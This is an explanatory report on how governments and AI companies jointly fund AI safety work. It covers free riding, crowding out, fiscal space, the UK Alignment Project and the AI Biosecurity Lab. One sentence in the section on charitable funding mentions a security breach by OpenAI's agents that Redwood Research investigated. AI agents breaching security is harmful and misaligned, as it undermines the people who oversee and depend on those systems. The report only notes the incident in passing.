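# Public-private partnerships for AI safety: who pays, who benefits and what comparable partnerships achieved

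## What joint public and private funding of AI safety is meant to achieve

A public-private partnership is a lasting arrangement in which a public body and private firms both contribute resources to a shared task and share its governance, risks or results. This excludes ordinary purchases, such as a government buying software from an AI company, and one-time donations. Governments have long used such partnerships to build infrastructure, and some now use them for AI safety, which covers the research, testing and safeguards that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The private partners are mostly frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models. The public partners include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and funds safety research, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

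Supporters expect joint funding to benefit both the firms and the public. They also expect it to give people better reasons to rely on AI companies, and to pay for safety work that a strained public budget could not cover alone.

The partners contribute more than cash. A company can make in-kind contributions (goods or services instead of money), such as computing credits for prepaid time on its machines, access to unreleased models, or the time of staff who know how those models work. A government can offer money and staff too, but it also has assets that companies cannot buy, namely classified knowledge about foreign attackers and legal powers such as licensing and security vetting. Combining several parties' contributions in one programme is called resource pooling.

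More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked public-private partnerships as the sixth most important priority for AI security. The agenda calls on governments to provide threat intelligence, vet people with access to sensitive systems, and invest in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and governments, and they disclosed that the firm could profit from such partnerships. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what people in the field want than of what would work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own models internally, proposes a more explicit trade in which companies accept government evaluation and oversight of that use in return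 for privileged access to government resources.

### Why markets may underprovide safety work

The economic case for public money starts from the idea of a public good, which benefits even those who did not pay for it and is not used up by sharing. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Ocean fish stocks are not a public good, because each catch leaves fewer fish for the next boat. A satellite network isn't one either. It can serve extra users at no loss to the rest, but its owner can shut out anyone who has not paid, so economists call it a club good.

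Published safety research is close to a pure public good. Once a laboratory has described a way to detect deception in a model, its rivals can use the method for free. But a government can share a classified warning about a planned theft of model files with only some companies, and can require cooperation in return. Partnerships that share secret information can therefore withhold it from companies that don't contribute, which partnerships producing open research can't do.

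When firms can benefit from safety work without paying for it, they free ride and leave the cost to others. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a firm bears the cost of the safety measures it takes, while much of the benefit goes elsewhere. If each firm waits for the others to pay, they spend less in total than they would collectively want. Blomquist and colleagues also raise two cautions about calling safety a public good. Treating safety as everyone's responsibility can dilute the responsibility of the few companies that build the most powerful systems. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so giving it away freely may spread dangerous abilities along with the protection.

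Companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and many potential AI harms fall on people who are not customers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Competition can weaken the incentive further, because a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

Nobody has measured the shortfall in AI safety funding well. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and argued instead from economic theory and other industries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and calls for more public and private research money. The worry is reasonable,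 but spending less on safety than on capabilities does not show that safety spending is too low. Car makers also spend more on cars than on crash tests. It is more useful to ask which kinds of safety work companies neglect.

### The safety work that firms pay for themselves

Companies pay for a good deal of AI safety work themselves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from those that hurt third parties, and frequent small harms from rare catastrophes. Customers who get hurt can leave, which gives firms a reason to protect them. Language models that present invented claims as fact put off business users, so a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals and needs no government money to try. The same incentive explains why companies have put so much work into refining reinforcement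 learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes the product both safer and better.

A company gets no clear competitive edge from spending heavily to prevent a rare catastrophe that may never happen, and startups under pressure to raise revenue have little patience for such distant returns. Trout's evidence that companies neglect these risks consists of press reports of rushed safety evaluations, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on the control of future superhuman systems, and a survey of machine learning experts. In the survey, 70% said that safety research should have more or much more priority. The share was the same when the examples of safety research included everyday harms such as biased decisions, but fewer people chose "much more". The evidence is consistent but not strong, since experts can easily overrate how much funding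 their own field deserves.

Tsoy (2026) models the commercial pressure mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One supplier provides a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. The agencies bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad advice, and either side can reduce these accidents by paying for more safety training data. Competition between the agencies generally pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This result is compatible with the claim that competition erodes safety, because Tsoy models small, visible errors that cost the agencies money and leaves out catastrophic risk.

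The supplier has a weaker incentive because it gains from safety only through the higher fee it can negotiate for a safer model. Under a subscription contract, it captures a share φ of what its safety work saves the agencies, where φ is its bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1. If φ is one half and the benefit of the supplier's data to the agencies is proportional to the square root of the amount of data, the supplier provides about a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies still collect some safety data of their own. The agencies would pay for more, but they negotiate separately and so have no way to pay for it jointly.

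Liability and insurance fill some of the gap for harm to third parties. A victim who never bought the product cannot switch to a competitor but can sue. The threat of a lawsuit deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay, because damage beyond that costs the owners nothing. Trout judged that the largest technology companies could pay a liability of 20 billion dollars, while many AI startups plausibly could not. Compulsory insurance can make firms account for such distant losses now, because insurers charge careless firms higher premiums every year.

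Insurers can also pay for research that their clients will not. Car insurers in the United States fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Trout's explanation is that three major insurers with 80% of the market can coordinate far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers. Ordinary policies typically exclude AI catastrophes, though, and Trout thinks suitable cover would need a government mandate. (Trout works for an AI insurer, which has an obvious interest in the idea, although the insurer did not fund the research.)

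That leaves two main candidates for public support: protection against rare disasters that mostly hurt outsiders, and exploratory research whose results rivals can copy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that some safety advances serve a common interest while giving a company hardly any competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Companies can do such work jointly more easily because they give up little by helping a rival.

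### A worked example: the shared test suite

Suppose the missing item is a standard set of tests that any developer can run on a model before release. It costs 10m to build, in any currency. It is worth 4m to each of four firms, which would otherwise write cruder tests of their own, and 30m to the public in avoided harm. The total benefit of 46m exceeds the cost, so the tests are worth building.

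No firm would build the tests alone, because it would spend 10m to gain 4m. If all four firms share the cost, each pays 2.5m and comes out 1.5m ahead. If one drops out, the other three can pay about 3.3m each and still gain a little, while the absent firm gets the full 4m for nothing. Each firm therefore has an incentive to drop out. But if two do, the remaining two would have to pay 5m each for something worth 4m to each of them, so the tests don't get built.

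Now suppose the government offers 6m if each firm puts in 1m. The public receives benefits worth 30m for its 6m, a net gain of 24m, and each firm receives benefits worth 4m for its 1m, a net gain of 3m.

| Who pays | Government pays | Each firm pays | Net gain to the public | Net gain to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and there is no suite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The four firms | 0 | 2.5m | 30m | 1.5m |
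| Government and firms together | 6m | 1m | 24m | 3m |
| Government alone | 10m | 0 | 20m | 4m |

The gains in each of the last three rows add up to 36m. Once the suite exists, the method of payment only moves money between taxpayers and shareholders. A partnership creates value when it gets something built that would otherwise not exist, or gets it built better or sooner.

The last row also shows how free riding can return. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, use the term "privileged group" for actors who gain so much from a public good that they will supply it whatever others do. The government in the example fits this description because it would be 20m ahead even if it paid the whole bill. If the firms believe that the government would go ahead regardless, each keeps its 1m and gains 4m instead of 3m. The government could offer its 6m only if all four firms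 pay, but it would struggle to convince anyone that it would walk away, because doing so would lose 20m of public benefit.

The government is in a better position when the project needs something money cannot buy. If the tests require access to unreleased models, the government cannot do the work alone, and the firms know that their contribution counts. Likewise, the firms need the government when the tests depend on classified knowledge. This mutual dependence is probably the best argument for partnership over public spending alone, and it has little to do with sharing costs.

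The arrangement can also fail in a way that is harder to see from outside. Suppose the four firms were about to build the suite themselves. The public would have received its 30m of benefit for free. Instead, the government spends 6m, the firms save 1.5m each, and the tests are the same. The additionality of the government's contribution, meaning the part that pays for work that would not otherwise have happened, is zero. The 6m has crowded out private money by replacing what the firms would have spent anyway.

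A government can rarely be sure whether firms would have built the suite without help, so let *p* be the probability that they would have. Paying gives the public a net 24m for certain, while waiting gives it 30m with probability *p*, so paying is better if *p* is below 0.8. If the public benefit were only 8m, paying would net 2m and waiting would be worth 8m times *p*, so the threshold would drop to 0.25. Large public benefits can therefore justify a subsidy even when some crowding out is likely. But the calculation depends on figures that the firms know better than the government does, and a firm that hopes for a subsidy has an incentive to say it would not have paid for the suite itself.

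Crowding out can also depend on which company gets the money. In Tsoy's model, each travel agency aims for a certain overall level of safety, counts what the supplier has already provided and pays for the rest. When the supplier does more, the agencies do correspondingly less, so the total stays the same until the agencies have stopped spending altogether. Up to that point, a subsidy to the supplier mostly saves the agencies money, while a subsidy to the agencies makes them aim for more safety. After that, it is better to subsidise the supplier. Real companies will not adjust this neatly, but a public funder should still find out who is already paying for safety before deciding which companies to subsidise.

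### Shared value and its critics

*Creating Shared Value* (Porter and Kramer, 2011) is a well-known source in business writing for the idea that a partnership can benefit a company and society at once. It uses the term shared value for business practices that make a firm more competitive while improving conditions in the communities around it. Porter and Kramer reject the assumption that social improvement must cost a firm money. Accidents, wasted energy and poorly trained workers are expensive for the firm too, so a company that reduces these problems may save money or find new customers.

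Porter and Kramer argue that shared value means increasing total value rather than redistributing it. Their example is cocoa farming in Côte d'Ivoire. Early studies suggested that fair trade, which pays farmers more for the same crop, could raise their incomes by 10% to 20%, while investment in better growing methods and local suppliers could raise them by more than 300% and also benefit buyers. Porter and Kramer also define value as benefits relative to costs, so the size of a joint fund, which is often used to report on partnerships, measures only the cost.

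Crane, Palazzo and colleagues (2014), in *Contesting the Value of "Creating Shared Value"*, granted that creating shared value had brought social goals into large companies' strategy meetings. But they called the idea unoriginal and argued that it overlooks conflicts between profit and public benefit. Many decisions offer no option that is good for everyone. A clothing brand that made sure its suppliers paid a living wage might lose much of its profit, and it could not avoid that trade-off by redesigning its business.

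Crane and colleagues used microfinance, which Porter and Kramer had praised, as a counterexample. Research on lenders to the poor found that the need to support themselves financially tended to pull them away from their social purpose. Crane and colleagues expected companies to pick the easy projects and publicise them while leaving their main business unchanged. The result would be "islands of win-win projects in an ocean of unsolved environmental and social conflicts". They also objected that Porter and Kramer presume that firms obey the law and ethical standards, when failure to do so is often the problem.

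In a reply printed in the journal, Porter and Kramer said they had never claimed that companies always behave well. They wrote that compliance with the law is a prerequisite for shared value, which goes further. They conceded that business cannot cure all of society's ills, but they thought their critics were engaged in wishful thinking. Companies had ignored earlier appeals, they argued, because those appeals asked them to give up their core purpose, whereas shared value changes companies' behaviour by appealing to their self-interest. Crane and colleagues responded that calling compliance a "prerequisite" overlooks all the difficult cases, since the painful trade-offs arise precisely in meeting legal and ethical duties. They preferred schemes such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets common rules for every participating company. They also doubted that anyone could show the 2011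 article had changed corporate behaviour, as Porter and Kramer claimed it had.

Porter and Kramer are right about motivation, at least for AI, because a partnership that costs a company more than it returns will probably not survive the next budget round. The critics have the better case on the conflict between profit and public benefit, because the reply to them moves the conflict elsewhere without resolving it. Building the test suite makes everyone better off, but if it finds a dangerous flaw a week before a lucrative release, the public will want a delay and the company may not. Shared value explains why the company helped pay for the tests, but gives no reason to expect the company to act on a result that hurts its business.

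Evidence of shared value would therefore have to show that both sides gained, after costs and compared with what would have happened without the partnership. The firm might gain cheaper testing, fewer incidents or knowledge it could not get elsewhere. The public might gain if developers use a method the partnership produced or fix a flaw it found. The strongest evidence comes from findings that were expensive for a company. If a partnership has produced none after several years, either its members' products are unusually safe or it has kept to easy projects.

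### A firm's record and a partner's endorsement

Reputational trust is the willingness of the public, customers or regulators to rely on a firm because of its record and who vouches for it. The two don't always match, because a firm with a poor record can acquire a respected partner and a careful firm may have nobody to vouch for it.

Outsiders can check a company's record against its promises without any partnership. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) does this with a scoring rubric for the pledges that AI companies made to the US government in 2023. For instance, a company that promised to share safety information with other firms has to share something beyond what it already publishes. A company's record is much less informative about the risk of rare disasters, because a reckless company and a careful one may both have gone ten years without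 a catastrophe. To judge that risk, people have to rely more heavily on someone who has examined the company from the inside.

The value of such an endorsement depends on what the endorser knows and what it loses by being wrong. Trout points out that insurers make credible certifiers because they pay when a product they called safe turns out not to be. A government partner may know more than any insurer, particularly if it has tested unreleased models with classified knowledge, but its incentives are less clear. An agency that depends on a company's goodwill for access or computing credits has a reason to soften its findings, and a minister who announced the partnership will want it to look like a success.

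Firms also share a reputation. Trout compares a major AI accident to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which hurt the whole American nuclear industry, not only the plant's owner. Companies therefore have an interest in one another's safety, but each is also tempted to let the others pay for it.

Companies also have to trust government. Ball, an American writer on AI policy, observes that firms will hesitate to share information if an aggressive regulator could later use it against them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) concludes that a neutral private body is somewhat better placed to collect this information, and cites the Frontier Model Forum, which already plays this role among AI companies. But the features that reassure companies, such as confidentiality and the absence of enforcement powers, are the ones most likely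 to make the public suspicious.

A rise in a company's poll ratings after it joins a partnership would be weak evidence that the partnership increased trust, since much else changes at the same time. Researchers can get better evidence by showing people the same safety finding with different funders named, which isolates the effect of the endorsement. They can also score the conduct of members and non-members before and after to test whether joining changes how companies behave. If the endorsement raises trust while conduct stays the same, the partnership has benefited the company but not the public.

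### Fiscal space

*Understanding Fiscal Space* (Heller, 2005), a discussion paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), defines fiscal space as budgetary room that lets a government fund a desired purpose without harming the sustainability of its finances. A government can create this room by raising taxes, cutting less useful spending, borrowing, receiving outside grants or having the central bank print money, which risks inflation. The definition also covers future years, so a government that opens a clinic must be able to pay the nurses later.

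Some later definitions of fiscal space are narrower. *Economic Preparedness* (Haksar, Moreno-Badia and colleagues, 2018) describes an IMF framework for measuring how far a country can temporarily raise its deficit without endangering its access to markets. The broader sense is still used, for example in Brookings' *Expanding fiscal space for priority investments* (2025), and is the one that fits claims about AI safety, which concern whether safety work gets funded at all.

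Heller was mostly sceptical that public-private partnerships create fiscal space. They do if the private partner is more efficient. But when a company finances a road and leases it to the state, it builds its cost of capital into the lease, so the government pays back most of today's savings in later years. The government may also have to cover the costs if the company goes bankrupt. Changing the accounting rules does not create fiscal space either, because the cost stays the same.

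This objection mostly does not apply to a company that gives money to a safety fund without asking for repayment, because its contribution resembles a grant. Heller's concern about grants was predictability. Steady support promised over several years creates more room for spending than the same total in uncertain yearly amounts, because a programme with permanent staff cannot shrink and grow at short notice. Grants may also weaken a government's effort to raise its own revenue. The equivalent in AI safety would be a finance ministry that cuts the public contribution because companies are contributing, so that private money crowds out public money.

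Heller was writing about poor countries such as Malawi, Tanzania and Zambia, whose position differs a good deal from that of the United States or the United Kingdom. A rich state can afford a research programme costing tens of millions, but the programme lacks priority. Ball expects that the US Congress might systematically underfund a body for governing frontier AI even if the body were well designed and had support from both parties. If so, private money gets around a political limit more than a financial one, and a partner that can leave at any time is making up for a funding decision that the legislature could reverse.

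The financial argument is stronger for very large projects. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) considers a joint effort by the United States, its allies and companies to develop frontier AI. Belfield notes that investors already expect a return from the technology and are willing to put in tens of billions, so a government could use their money instead of borrowing the whole sum. The drawbacks are shared control and more people with access to secrets. The same investors would not have this reason to fund safety research that brings them no return, so a high ratio of private to public money in AI development is a poor guide to what a safety partnership can raise.

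A gain in fiscal space can be confirmed by identifying a specific cost that the public budget would otherwise have carried, and checking that a partner now pays it for several years without being repaid through later contracts. Computing credits count only to the extent that the government would have bought the computing itself. In the test-suite example, the gain is 4m, the difference between what the government pays in a partnership and what it would have paid alone. If the government would never have paid for the work alone, the partnership still produces something useful, but it adds 6m to public spending and saves nothing.

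## The Alignment Project, a research fund shared by governments, companies and charities

The Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study AI alignment and control. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and control means stopping a system from causing harm even when it tries to. AISI leads the fund, and other governments, companies, charities and private investors contribute to it. Much of the work is exploratory research that companies have little commercial reason to fund alone.

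The UK government announced the fund in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* on 30 July 2025, with more than £15m in backing. Nine partners joined the AI Security Institute, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the British agencies UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences. The fund offered researchers grants of up to £1m and a share of up to £5m in AWS computing credits. Companies could also get venture capital.

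The fund was large for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) compared it with the roughly $12m that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) The fund was modest by government standards, since ARIA alone had already announced a £59m programme on AI safety.

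The fund soon ran short of money. In November 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, posted on Bluesky that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that the fund needed another £13m to £17m. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three private funders joined in February 2026. They brought the total to £27m, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). The extra £12m was just under the range Irving had given. OpenAI gave £5.6m, which is 47% of the new money and 21% of the whole fund.

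### Who paid how much

The fund's announcements give amounts for only two contributors, OpenAI and AWS, and don't break down the rest between the governments, Microsoft, Anthropic, the charities and the investors. It is also unclear whether the £27m total includes the AWS credits or any venture capital. Resolution, a research nonprofit whose founders include members of the AISI team that ran the fund, calls it a £30m project.

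Company money therefore makes up at least a fifth of the fund. If the £27m includes the AWS credits and researchers use all of them, the known company share rises to 39%, not counting whatever Microsoft and Anthropic gave. The published figures don't show whether most of the fund is corporate or public and charitable.

Without a breakdown of each funder's contribution, outsiders can't work out how much the UK government spent. They therefore can't tell how much fiscal space the partnership created, or whether the government contributed less because companies were contributing more. AWS's cloud credits make the accounts even harder to interpret, because AWS sets their price and may spend much less than their face value to provide them.

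The evidence is better on whether OpenAI's grant funded research that would otherwise have gone unfunded. In November AISI had more good proposals than it could fund. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the grant as a way to fund more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the fund's average of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's money paid for about 12 projects.

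AISI could not have paid for those 12 projects from its existing funds, but another funder might have. Coefficient Giving committed $160m to a single alignment organisation five months later, so a charity could perhaps have closed the gap, in which case OpenAI's contribution mostly saved that charity money. The British government could also have found £5.6m if it had given the work higher priority.

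### From 800 applications to 60 grants

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Each began as a short outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. Officials checked that the applicants were eligible and financially sound, then AISI experts known as research sponsors judged the outlines. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (AISI, 2025) sets out the five criteria they used: whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, original and of practical use, and whether the team looked capable of delivering it. Failing any one was enough for rejection. The published timetable allowed only one week between the application deadline and the first results.

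AISI shortlisted 101 applicants. Each worked with a research sponsor for three or four weeks to improve the research plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel because someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal may argue for it.

Sixty projects in eight countries won funding, a success rate of at most 7.5%. Roughly one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, and 59% of shortlisted applicants got a grant. The average grant was £450,000, near the middle of the advertised range of £50,000 to £1m. If the total awarded includes £5m of credits, the average cash grant is closer to £367,000.

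The fund pays researchers in monthly instalments after the work is done, as long as they meet agreed milestones. The researchers own what they develop, and the fund gets a free worldwide licence to use it.

Applicants had to explain why they needed the money, but need was not one of the five criteria. AISI is stricter with its smaller Challenge Fund, for which it asks for research that would not happen without the fund's support (AISI, *Grants*). A test like this is useful in a fund open to well-resourced universities and companies, even though applicants have an obvious reason to say they meet it.

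### What the grants pay for

AISI highlighted three projects to show the range. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should not pursue aims of its own. The system also tracks the sources of its information and how reliable they are.

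The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a more theoretical project, which applies mechanism design to AI systems. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out which rules will lead self-interested parties to a desired outcome. One of their questions concerns memory. A developer can make an AI system forget something, which no employer can do with a worker, and this may offer new ways to shape the system's behaviour.

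Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein helped develop an alternative whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it at a meaningful scale to see whether it lets developers steer training towards better-aligned models.

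An AI company might well have paid for the Stanford project, because an optimiser that trained models faster or more predictably would be worth money. The work on mechanism design has a less obvious commercial buyer.

It is too early to judge the fund by its results. AISI expected most projects to last between six months and two years, with one year as the default, so many that started in early 2026 will finish in 2027. The fund's website describes the awards but reports no findings yet.

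### What the partners wanted

British ministers mostly talked about trust, though at the launch the government also spoke of national security and of keeping Britain competitive. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government's announcement of February 2026, quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". But if alignment research showed that advanced systems are hard to control, people ought to trust AI less, and a government that funds the research to speed up adoption may not welcome that finding.

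OpenAI said that companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. It wanted outsiders to explore ideas unlike its own, in case today's methods stop working as models improve. This plausibly benefits both OpenAI and others. For a few million pounds, OpenAI gets to see dozens of ideas that its own staff would probably not pursue, and everyone else can use them too.

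The other partners gave shorter explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it was urgent to understand how increasingly intelligent systems work. John Davies of AWS said the credits would let researchers stress-test the safety of AI models. Cloud companies commonly give credits away because researchers who learn to use their machines may become paying customers, but Davies did not mention this. ARIA hoped for mathematically rigorous methods that would complement its own programme, and Schmidt Sciences wanted to draw scientists from other fields into alignment.

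### Whether companies could influence the selection

OpenAI probably had little influence on the first round. Applications closed in September 2025, and AISI had reviewed them before OpenAI joined. OpenAI also said that its funding does not influence the selection process.

The fund's rules allow funders more influence than that statement suggests. The application guidance allows every funder to review and score proposals by its own criteria, and those reviews inform the final decisions. Funders other than the UK government may attach their own conditions to a grant, according to AISI's *How to apply*. When an applicant asked whether researchers would be free to publish, AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the project, and that applicants should clarify the requirements with the funder before releasing results (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*,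 2025). Venture capital funding might come with further limits to protect commercial information.

Under these rules, the Alignment Project looks more like a shared application process than a single fund, because each funder can choose what to support. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) called it a "funding consortium". The arrangement lets some partners invest in companies while others only make grants, and it lets a charity with a narrow mission stick to it. But a company could also avoid funding a project that might embarrass it, without having to veto the project.

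AISI has not disclosed whether any company scored proposals or restricted publication. It could clear up most of this uncertainty by publishing who paid for each project, who scored the proposal and on what terms the researchers may publish.

Some of the fund's seven expert advisers also have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Bengio's organisation, LawZero, received a grant. AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing who receives grants, and it undertook to consider conflicts of interest when assessing applications. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it means that people with ties to AI companies are helping to decide which questions count as alignment research.

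The strongest argument against company funding is that a company could bias research by influencing which questions get asked, without tampering with any results. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* (2025) argued that relying heavily on corporate partners raised questions about the project's independence, especially as the companies also control access to the most powerful systems. AISI also has reasons outside the fund to stay on good terms with some of these companies, because it tests their models under voluntary arrangements.

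Irving (2026), who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote in a farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, that safety work inside AI companies tends to stay within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. If companies apply the same preferences to the outside research they fund, their money will buy more of what they already do. The first round gives little sign of this, since it included economists, cognitive scientists and mathematicians. But in one of its criteria, AISI asks applicants to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators, which may favour improvements to existing methods over evidence that companies should abandon them.

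Without company money, the first round would have funded at least a dozen fewer projects, a large loss for the sake of avoiding an influence that nobody has shown. The fund would lose less by accepting the money but ending companies' right to score proposals. A company that still gave under those terms would also be a more convincing donor.

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, said in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) that the UK should avoid depending too much on foreign technology giants. Boost competes with two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, but that does not make his point about dependence wrong. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27m a rounding error next to the trillions going into AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850bn. OpenAI's grant was less than a thousandth of 1% of that. The comparison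 suggests that OpenAI could have covered the entire gap that Irving described without much difficulty, although a valuation is not cash.

### The second round

In February 2026 AISI said that applications for the next round would open that summer, and in March its *Our priority research areas* still gave the same expected timing. By August AISI had changed the fund's main page, *The Alignment Project*, to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer further academic grants.

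AISI gave no reason. The reason may be that it lost the people who ran the fund. In May, Irving announced a move back to California for family reasons and a plan to start a nonprofit there. In June, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reported in the newsletter *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team had joined the research group Timaeus to found Sequent, later renamed Resolution. The dates fit, but they don't prove that the departures stopped the second round. The donors may have declined to give again, or AISI may have wanted to see results first. A permanent shortage of public money is less likely, because the government increased AISI's budget in October.

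Whatever the cause, researchers who planned to apply in the summer could not. Heller's point about unpredictable grants applies here, because a university cannot hire a postdoctoral researcher with money from a round that may not happen. The AISI grants page still featured two other schemes. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, pays up to £200,000 per project, and an earlier scheme had selected 20 projects on AI's risks to wider society. Neither replaces a fund that could award £1m for alignment research.

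### Funds that work without a government

The AI Safety Fund is the closest private equivalent to the Alignment Project. Companies and charities pay for it, and the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, counts it as one of its initiatives. Like the Alignment Project, it pools money from several donors, so it can reduce free riding among the companies that take part. But no public body separates the companies from the researchers who study their products, so even with careful reviewers, sceptics will be harder to convince that the companies did not choose the research questions.

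A company can also fund safety research by itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's product. The grants were for research on models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, anyone can download, and the company had just released two such models. Grants like these are quick and useful, but they are a small fraction of the average Alignment Project award, and researchers can spend them only on the company's product.

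Charities can give much larger sums. In July 2026 Resolution announced a $160m grant from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026), the grant has a base of $108m and up to $52m more, depending on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported.

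The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to announce its first awards, and had to look for more money during that time. Part of the difference is that assessing one organisation led by well-known researchers is quicker than comparing 800 unfamiliar applicants. A charity with one decision-maker also has no partners to consult and no public procurement rules to follow.

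The slower process had an advantage, though, because an open competition reached researchers in 42 countries, many of them in fields with no previous connection to AI safety. Resolution plans to grow to between 40 and 80 staff in two years and does not intend to hire people who need a lot of mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this may leave fewer opportunities for beginners. They have a small budget for passing grants on to others, but a public fund is better suited to bringing new people into the field.

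Resolution's founders also considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to its models. They decided against it partly because they "might need to yell". If their research found only reasons to think that alignment is very hard, they expected it to be easier to say so loudly from outside. Their reason was about working for a company, not taking its money, but a researcher who depends on a company's next grant faces a milder form of the same pressure.

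Charitable money may not stay independent of the industry either. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving, about as much as the whole Alignment Project is worth. Stan put the next wave of such giving at $40bn a year and wrote that it depended on two AI companies listing on the stock market. Resolution likewise expects large sums from the OpenAI Foundation and from donors who become rich when Anthropic goes public. This money would come from the success of the firms whose products the researchers study, although the donors need not take orders from those firms and many may care more about safety than about their shares. If the firms lost value, the safety budget would shrink too.

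## The UK AI Biosecurity Lab, built on public cash and company credits

The AI Biosecurity Lab is a research organisation that the British government is setting up to defend against biological threats, including ones that AI makes easier to create. The government announced it on 24 October 2026 and valued the support behind it at up to £300m, of which £100m is public money. The rest comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of it is cash. Credits make up most of the headline figure, so not knowing their real value matters more here than it did for the Alignment Project, where they were a modest part of the support.

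### What each partner promised

OpenAI will provide £100m in computing and model credits, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Computing credits let researchers run software they choose, while model credits pay for use of the company's models. OpenAI will also give the lab trusted access to its most capable relevant models through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. Trusted access typically lets vetted users work with models or functions that a company withholds from the public.

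Anthropic will provide up to £100m in model credits, trusted access and dedicated technical support. Because this is a maximum for all three, outsiders can't tell how much of it the lab will be able to spend on running models. OpenAI's figure seems to cover credits alone. HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), described the whole £200m as AI model credits, omitting the access and support in Anthropic's offer.

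Two other companies will take part but have not said how much their help is worth. Basecamp Research, a London start-up, will share its AI models for biology and its expertise. Google DeepMind's scientists will join research projects. The company has not promised access to its Gemini and science models, but says it "will look to provide" it.

The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. The Cabinet Office wants it to recruit as AISI does and to move as fast as a company, and hopes that philanthropists will add money later. It has not named the committee's members or said who will appoint the lab's leaders. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government also had not named a director, site or start date, or said what period the £100m covers. That sum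 would pay for a large laboratory over three years but a fairly small one over ten.

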